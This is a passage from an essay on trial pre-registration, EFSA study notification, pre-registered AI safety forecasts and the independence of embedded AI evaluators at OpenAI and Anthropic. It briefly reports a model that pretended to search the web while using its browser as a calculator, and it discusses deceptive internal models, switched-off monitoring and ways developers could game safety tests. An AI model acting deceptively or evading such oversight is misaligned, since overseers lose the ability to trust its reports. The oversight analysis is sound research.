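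But other things changed around 2000 besides registration. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. There were no unregistered trials after 2000 to compare with. Kaplan and Irvin accept that they cannot show that registration caused the decline.

Two details in their data add to the doubt. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before then, so their researchers can only have registered them partway through. The number of trials in which treatment significantly reduced deaths also fell, from 5 of the 24 earlier trials that reported deaths to at most 1 of the 25 later ones. That fall could be chance,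 but if it is real, less outcome switching is unlikely to be the cause, because deaths are hard to redefine.

### When nobody enforces the rules

American law requires researchers to register many trials of drugs and medical devices within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must post a summary of the results within 12 months of finishing data collection on the main outcome. The law doesn't cover the earliest trials in people or any observational studies, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

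Many researchers miss the legal deadline for reporting clinical trial results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, called compliance "poor, and not improving" and suspected a lack of enforcement. Only 1,722 of the 4,209 trials they checked (41%) had their results reported on time, according to *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*. Trials funded by the US government had a worse record than those funded by industry, so commercial interest cannot be the only reason results are late or missing.

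An internal analysis by the FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had submitted no results. This may not be an improvement, because the figure excludes trials that submitted results late. The law firm King & Spalding also pointed out in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the FDA did not say which years it had examined.

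The FDA can fine companies and researchers up to $10,000 a day for failing to publish required trial results, but its website shows no fines in the past five years, Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. In March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Two lawyers told Al-Faruque that some of them may not know about the rule or may forget the deadline. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent formal notices to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

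Companies seem to do better when the FDA has asked for a particular study. When the agency approves a drug, it often requires further research or accepts a company's promise to do some. Companies completed this work for nearly nine out of ten of these drugs and published the vast majority of the results, according to *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, a news item from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

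### Why regulators accept companies' own drug trials

Drug regulators accept trials that the manufacturer designs and pays for because they rely on much more than a public registry. In the United States, a company must send the FDA its protocol before it gives a new drug to people. Before late-stage trials, it usually discusses the main outcome measure with FDA staff. When it applies for approval, it submits data on individual patients. FDA statisticians can then rerun the analysis according to the original plan, and inspectors can visit clinics to compare the data with patients' records.

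The FDA had the plans and the data, and it judged both trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine negative, but the journal article about them led with a significant benefit.

These powers let the agency check how a company ran and analysed its trials, and a company that expects an expert to rerun its analysis has good reason to do it properly. The powers do less to prevent designs that favour the drug, since the FDA may accept a comparison with placebo when doctors would rather know how the new drug compares with an old one. If an AI developer registered a plan but kept the raw results to itself, outsiders could check that it had reported the promised outcome but not that the figure was right.

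### The EU's register of food-safety studies

The EU has a rule to stop companies from hiding unwelcome studies of food ingredients, pesticides and similar products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) requires a company that plans to apply for approval to notify EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, of each study it commissions to support the application. The company must give the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the start and planned end dates. Laboratories in the EU must also notify EFSA of these studies, so a company would need the laboratory's help to hide one.

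If an application relies on a study that was never notified to EFSA, or omits one that was, EFSA treats the application as invalid unless the company has a good reason. The company can fix the problem and reapply, but EFSA will not start checking the new application for another six months. The duty to notify covers studies that companies commissioned or carried out from 27 March 2021, according to EFSA's *The novel food application process* (2025).

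EFSA has used this power to reject ten of the first 19 applications for new kinds of food that it checked under the rules, according to the trade site Meat-Milk. All ten were rejected because of problems with the notification of studies, though some of the companies may have misunderstood a new rule rather than hidden anything. Still, EFSA can enforce its rule just by refusing to start work on an application the company wants approved, whereas the FDA has to pursue a researcher who posts no results.

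The rule has gaps. Companies must notify EFSA "without delay," which does not clearly require them to do so before the study starts. They don't have to describe their methods or name a main outcome, so they could still switch outcomes. EFSA publishes the notifications only after it receives an application, so the public may never hear of alarming studies on a product the company abandoned.

The rules are stricter for a company that wants to renew an approval. It must explain how it will carry out its new studies, and EFSA then asks the public to comment on the design. In a serious controversy, the European Commission can also ask EFSA to commission studies of its own. A regulation of November 2025, published on EUR-Lex, extends the duty to notify studies so that it covers many other chemicals from November 2027, and requires member states to set penalties.

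### AI tests that researchers have registered

A few AI researchers, including some at OpenAI, have begun to pre-register their tests. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They used these counts to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release.

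On March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released, the team registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by the model. The team then improved its method and registered new forecasts on April 20. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day.

The team predicted in its registration that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one, but the results did not support this. The team also predicted that the forecasts would be more accurate than estimates from the difficult prompts OpenAI normally uses for testing. If the new method were no better than this old one, the chance of a result at least this favourable would have been 13% with the March forecasts and 0.6% with the April ones. The team then found an error that had made the old method look worse, and correcting it raised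 the April figure to 4.7%.

The corrected result is just below the usual 5% cut-off, but Williams and colleagues say that nobody should treat it as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the results. They also report that their worst forecast, about a model that used its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 21 times too low. Without a registration, a less scrupulous team could have published the 0.6% and left out the rest.

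None of the registered predictions included a level of misbehaviour that would have stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.4. The study was an honest test of a forecasting method, but it did not commit the company to any decision about acceptable risk.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a way to stop researchers from adjusting a test until it gives the answer they want. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered their protocol on March 25, 2026, and then applied it to six models that companies released later. Outside researchers could not have tried the test on those models beforehand, but a developer could try it on its own next model, which it has before anyone else does.

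### A sample registration

The registration below is for an imaginary study of whether Developer X should release a model that might help people make a biological weapon. It reuses the three inputs from the earlier calculation of this risk.

| Item | Entry, lodged on 1 March |
|---|---|
| Harm | A biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people and would have failed without the model's help. |
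| Threshold | A yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. The national regulator set this limit last year. |
| Version | The model and safeguards as they stood on 1 March. |
| Source for attempts | The regulator will choose ten experts. Each will give a cautious upper estimate, and the analysts will use the median. |
| Source for added chance of success | A university will give 300 beginners the model without its safeguards for a month. Each one who completes a set of harmless substitute tasks will count as a successful attacker. |
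| Source for safeguard failures | Outside testers will make 600 separate attempts to get dangerous help from the model. |
| Uncertainty | For both tests, the analysts will use the upper 95% confidence limit, not the observed rate. |
| Doubtful data | Someone who has not seen the results will decide what to exclude. |
| Earlier tests | Developer X has run two smaller trials of this model. Their results are attached. |
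| Result that blocks release | The three figures multiply to more than 1 in 100,000. |
| Changes to the plan | The analysts will date and explain each change, and will also report the result under the original plan. |
| Publication | Within 60 days of the last test, even if Developer X cancels the model. The regulator will decide what to remove for security. |

Suppose the experts' figure is 0.2 attempts a year and none of the 300 beginners completes the tasks. A true success rate of 1% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time, so the analysts must use 1%. If all 600 attacks on the safeguards fail, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 0.5%. The risk is then

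0.2 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000,

and the model just passes. If one attack had succeeded, the upper limit would have risen to about 0.8% and the risk to about 1 in 63,000, which would block the release.

Using the upper limit removes a developer's incentive to run small trials that miss real effects. If only 30 beginners had taken part and none had succeeded, the analysts would have had to use almost 10% instead of 1%, and the model would have failed.

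This caution leads to a high rate of false alarms. Safeguards that fail once in 1,000 attempts are five times better than this example requires, but there is a 45% chance that at least one of 600 attacks on them will succeed. Developer X could make false alarms less common by paying for a larger test that allows a few failures. Multiplying three cautious figures also makes the result more cautious than any one of them. The regulator might reasonably prefer a less strict rule, but should choose it before the tests begin.

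### Could Developer X still get the answer it wants?

The most obvious way to cheat is to run the tests in private first. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that social media companies can test designs privately and publicly declare only one that is likely to suit them. Developer X might discover that beginners do badly on one kind of laboratory task, then register a trial of that task. Recruiting new participants would not correct this bias, because the task really would be harder. The regulator should therefore choose the tasks, or at least see the results of every earlier trial.

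Developer X could also run the whole study first and register it only if the safeguards passed. Safeguards that fail 0.5% of the time have a 5% chance of withstanding all 600 attacks in a test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. Europe's rule for laboratories would help, since outside testers could notify the regulator of every test they carry out for a developer. It would not cover tests by Developer X's own staff, so the accuracy of the entry on earlier tests would depend on their honesty and on protection for anyone who reports an omitted test.

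Models may also change during the study, as Facebook's news feed did during the 2020 election research. The sample ties the result to one version, so if Developer X updates the safeguards in May, it has to repeat the 600 attacks. A model's behaviour may also change after release. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted the models' instructions. Developer X could register a protocol that applies to every later version, much as the researchers who planned for future models did, and repeat the cheaper tests after each update.

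A public plan for testing biological weapons could help attackers. Developer X could give the full plan to the regulator and publish only a hash, a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different code. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its prompts, predictions and pass marks in this way, and ruled out editing the file later, even to fix a flaw.

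A hash can prove that a plan has not changed, but not that it was the only plan. Developer X could register hashes for ten different plans and reveal only the one the model passed. To prevent this, the registry would have to list every hash under the company's name and require the company to account for each one. The company should also have to publish the three figures and the decision, since these reveal nothing about how to make a weapon.

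Registration is weakest where the assessment depends on judgement. No test can establish how many serious attempts terrorists will make. If the experts had estimated one attempt every 11 years instead of one every five, the model would have passed even if two of the 600 attacks on its safeguards had succeeded. The beginners may also be a poor guide to real attackers, who face more steps than the substitute tasks include but may have more skill and several years to work.

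Some harms are also too rare to test for directly. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. A developer could register such a simulation and truthfully report finding no catastrophes, but there would be about a 90% chance of that result even if the failure did occur at that rate.

Developer X would at least have to publish its assumptions before it knew which ones would give the answer it wanted, and critics could object before the launch. But the sample registration also relies on a university and a team of outside testers, whose results can be trusted only to the extent that they are free to report that the model failed.

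## Are outside evaluators of AI developers independent?

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside a developer that test its models or check its safety claims. Until recently, most of them saw only what a developer chose to send them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to internal systems and staff. These evaluators do not report to the developer's managers, and at least two of them, METR and the nonprofit research lab Transluce, take no payment from the companies they assess. But the developer decides what they see, can remove confidential information from their reports, and does not have to invite them back.

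Evaluators have good reasons to want to work inside AI developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model test it too late. The problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, for example, arose much earlier in development. The danger can also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, which a test of the model alone will not reveal. The argument is sound, although Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator.

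Developers have tended to see outside testing as a supplement to their own. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes some assessors who check whether a developer ran its tests properly and others who use their own methods. It leaves developers to decide when to bring in assessors and how thorough the assessment should be.

### The conditions evaluators ask for

Evaluators have tried to set common terms through the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In December 2025, the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Evaluators who follow AEF-1 must be free of organisational or financial control by the developer. They must also publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and disclose any conflicts relevant to the evaluation. They can also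 use the checklist to tell readers what conditions they worked under. METR did so in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several developers. Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

The forum asked for considerably more in an open letter in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

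1. **Independence.** The developer should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control.
2. **Several evaluators.** Developers should admit more than one organisation and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff.
3. **Openness.** Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their evidence. The developer should have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
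4. **Protection from retaliation.** An evaluator that reaches an unwelcome conclusion should not have to fear a lawsuit or the loss of its funding.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments can see, except for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The exception for intellectual property could exclude much of what the third condition covers, because a developer can plausibly call almost any detail of how it trains a model a trade secret. The letter also doesn't specify what a company should do with the findings, so a developer could meet all five conditions and still release a model after reading a damning report on it.

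The signatories included people at Transluce, METR and other organisations that might do this work, as well as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

### What OpenAI promised and what it agreed to

On September 12, a few days before the letter came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would give independent evaluators "employee-like access," according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By then, details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people in the field, and Anthropic had said that it would bring in embedded evaluators.

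On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners with different arrangements: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people have four months with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, after redactions |
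| Goodfire | Its researchers analyse the inside of models to help monitor and debug training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | One very large training run, within which METR sets its own priorities | Its findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | Its staff have six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests of alignment | One report, on released models only, after redactions |

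Transluce's access is not what Altman had promised. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides. OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable things to screen for, but needing OpenAI's approval means that Transluce does not fully control its own team.

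Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who wants to warn Apollo about a dropped test could therefore do so only with the company's knowledge. Under those terms, the TEPCO engineers who no longer believed the official tsunami figure would have been the people least likely to come forward, although they were the ones an outsider most needed to meet.

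Apollo is also limited in what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI's monitoring was switched off for a week in October, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be wrong and a formal statement makes OpenAI answerable for its accuracy, but it also means that readers may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

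The redaction terms give the evaluators some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report and can tell readers if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. A list like Transluce's would have helped the academics who studied Facebook in 2020, because they and Meta later remembered one request for data differently.

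The most serious restriction is that Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will examine at least one such model, and the public report would leave that model out even if it were the most deceptive of those examined. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there too. An alarming result would therefore at least reach people above the managers in charge of the launch, but the committee would decide whether to tell anyone else.

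OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. There is no official standard, but the forum had published AEF-1 almost a year earlier and its letter two months earlier. Mowshowitz seems right that people should be glad OpenAI let credible evaluators in when nobody forced it to, and should also point out that it has not kept Altman's promise. The pilots may lead to something better, and Transluce already plans a broader assessment for early 2027.

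Former OpenAI employees are less hopeful. In October, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the firings had made colleagues afraid to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal a month before. This is one side of an employment dispute, and outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI had good grounds for the firings. But if the fear is real, it matters because evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look.

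### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic has given METR more access than OpenAI has given anyone, as far as the published terms show. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture would not meet the forum's first condition if it did other significant business with Anthropic.

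METR's earlier work for Anthropic had weaker protections. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or to veto it altogether, which might have kept it from being published. Anthropic used neither right, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Michael Wagner's description of the Facebook project, "independence by permission," fits this arrangement. Readers can trust the review only because the reviewers explained the veto and said that Anthropic had not used it.

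The new arrangement had its first big test in November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it let METR use its models for free.

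METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. This is believable, since rivals would want to know how a company speeds up its research.

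METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Nobody outside the two organisations can check, because they cannot see that evidence. As with the reanalysis of Harvard's air pollution data, the public must still trust a group whose evidence it cannot examine. This is an improvement only because the second group has less to gain from a reassuring answer than the first.

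METR did use its position to correct the public record. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described AI's boost to the pace of its research as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

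Both versions were accurate. They differed in emphasis, as the Reactor Safety Study and its executive summary did, though on a much smaller scale, and only someone who had read both documents could have noticed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's decision to include the second point suggests that it wasn't merely trying to please Anthropic.

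### Who pays the evaluators?

The evaluators have chosen different ways to support themselves, and each has its own weakness.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that it generally asks clients to pay a fair market price for its work, at least until the field develops something better. It refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules are sensible, but they don't remove the hope of being hired again, which led auditors in Gujarat to slant their reports in favour of the factories that had picked them.

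METR is funded mainly by donations and refuses any from employees of frontier AI companies. It has taken no money from the companies themselves, though it accepts free use of their models. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Judging by its stated funding, METR is the most financially independent of the evaluators here. The free use of models is a possible threat to that independence, because METR describes it as significant and a developer could stop providing it.

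Transluce also relies on donations, but accepts them from developers' employees. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These donations were unrestricted, so the donors could not tell Transluce how to spend them. None of its revenue came from the companies themselves, and Transluce had done no paid evaluations.

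Few organisations publish such figures, and Transluce deserves credit for doing so, but the figures are still uncomfortable. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI together supplied 38% of its revenue, and Anthropic's employees gave more than five times as much as OpenAI's. When Transluce assesses OpenAI, its largest disclosed group of industry donors works for OpenAI's main rival. Nobody has shown that this affects its work, and a donor at Anthropic may want Anthropic tested harder. But a harsh report on Anthropic could cost Transluce far more in donations than one on OpenAI.

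Transluce's funding may also depend on Anthropic's success. If donors give the same number of Anthropic shares every year, for example, a scandal that cut the share price by a quarter would cut Transluce's revenue by 8%. An evaluator funded this way would have a financial stake in the company's reputation even if it never spoke to its donors.

The 38% may also understate the connection. Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money. It would not count someone who left Anthropic last year with $20 million in shares and donated some of them this year, or a foundation whose founder had invested in AI companies.

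*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is mainly about this last kind of tie. Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of undisclosed company ties in social media research, traced the connections among AI companies, charities and the forum's members. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they will do the most good. Many of its supporters worry about catastrophes caused by AI.

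Bak-Coleman judges the evaluators by METR's own policy, which requires staff to ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict of interest would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. He also asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity with oil money had funded the inspectors.

The comparison is only partly apt, because an oil company's shareholders would rarely pay people to warn that oil might destroy civilisation, whereas many of these donors fund evaluators because they fear AI. If their money has biased the evaluators, it could have made them too ready to find danger, more attentive to distant catastrophes than to present harms, or gentler with a company they think of as careful than with its rivals. Bak-Coleman maps who is connected to whom and does not try to show that any evaluation was wrong. He asks whether the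 public can be expected to regard the evaluators as independent, and appearances matter to that question.

### Moving between evaluators and developers

People connected with the forum replied to Bak-Coleman's first essay by pointing him to AEF-1, a 19-page standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the standard for making no use of the large literature on conflicts of interest and for lacking rules that medical journals have had for years.

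The AEF-1 checklist asks whether anyone working on an evaluation *simultaneously* works for the developer or a direct competitor. A person who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no, as can someone who recently finished a consulting contract there or is waiting for a job offer. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months.

These gaps have occurred in practice. One member of METR's team at Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but METR still correctly answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025, joined METR and contributed to its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not include his old job. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, contributed to the system card for GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that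 evaluated the model.

The three cases are not equally worrying. Cunningham left OpenAI after a dispute over its research, so his past seems at least as likely to have made him harsh as lenient. The job talks are more worrying, but Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR seems to have volunteered information that the checklist did not require. This is to METR's credit, and it also suggests that the standard requires less than a conscientious evaluator already discloses. Experiments on biased advice suggest that disclosure alone may not be enough here, and METR could have taken the person off the project.

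AEF-1 also deals poorly with competitors. It bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't bar a rival from doing so, although the evaluator must disclose any shares a rival owns in it. Goodfire, for example, is now working inside OpenAI to assess it, and may be partly owned by Anthropic, which invested in April 2025. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may be very useful, but the public should not count it as an independent check.

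A ban on hiring from developers would be a mistake, because few people elsewhere know how these models are built. Some of the movement has also helped the evaluators. Mikita Balesni, one of the three employees OpenAI fired, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI and took part in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A waiting period would deal with the worst cases with less harm than a ban. Evaluators could agree not to take a job with a developer for a year after assessing it. OpenAI's protocols for its new assessors include a heading on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods," so they may already go further than AEF-1 on this point.

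A waiting period would not cover the organisation itself. Transluce expects to agree the details of its larger assessment with OpenAI at about the time it finishes its report on the pilot. Its staff will therefore be writing about a company whose permission they need for their next project, though they may be entirely honest and have already published terms that do not reflect well on OpenAI.

### Audits that the law requires

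An outside evaluator is in a stronger position when a developer is required to admit it than when the developer chooses to. Illinois will be the first American state to require this. Its law, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

How much an audit shows will depend largely on what the auditors check. An accountant can compare a company's books with accounting rules that the company did not write. If an AI auditor only checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass easily, while one that promises a great deal may fail. Anthropic and OpenAI both leave the acceptable level of risk to their own judgement, so an auditor could confirm that the required people had signed the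 required documents without learning whether the risk was low.

Audits also vary greatly in depth. A January 2026 proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers. Auditors examine particular systems for a limited time at the lowest level, and continuously verify the company's claims at the highest, using methods that should work even if someone inside the company is trying to deceive them. Readers could use the levels to compare two reports that are both labelled independent audits.

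On that scale, Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI seem closest to the bottom. METR went deeper in its eleven weeks at Anthropic, but made only a single assessment of one question. A yearly audit in Illinois could also fall near the lower end, depending on how much the auditors are allowed to see. None of these would reliably catch a developer that tried to hide something, because a short visit gives an evaluator little time to work out which questions to ask.

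### Who else could appoint and pay them?

The simplest alternative is for a government to employ the evaluators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this with its resident inspectors, who work at nuclear plants and whom Bak-Coleman sees as the unacknowledged model for embedded evaluators. Plant operators pay fees that cover most of the commission's budget, but they can't choose their inspector or end the inspections. AI developers have so far copied the on-site placement but not the government employment.

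Governments may struggle to hire enough people who understand the most advanced models, and ministers may want a leading domestic developer to pass. A regulator could instead accredit private evaluators, assign them to developers, as in the Gujarat experiment, and pay them from a levy on the industry.

The cost should not be an obstacle. Suppose a resident team of ten people costs $5 million a year. That would be 1% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the level at which New York's law begins to apply, and 0.025% for one with revenue of $20 billion. If the levy were a fixed share of revenue, the largest developers would pay most of the cost, and no evaluator would know whose money had paid for which assessment.

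A weaker reform, which would need no new agency, could let OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee choose the evaluators, approve their access and settle disputes over redactions. At present the committee receives the evaluators' full findings and hears their complaints, but OpenAI's managers make the first decision on access and redactions. In the United States, a committee of independent directors already hires a listed company's financial auditor, so that the executives who prepared the accounts do not choose who checks them. The reform would have the same limit as letting a developer's risk team report to the board, since directors also want the company to do well.

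Changing who appoints the evaluators would do less to address how closely connected they are to one another. The forum has only twelve members, and Bak-Coleman found that many share funders, board members and former colleagues. If a regulator picked two of them at random to assess the same model and they agreed, that might be as much because they share an outlook as because of the evidence. The pool needs people from other backgrounds, such as aviation safety, public health and financial auditing, even though they would take time to learn how AI models work. A levy could pay for their training before the first audits in Illinois are due.
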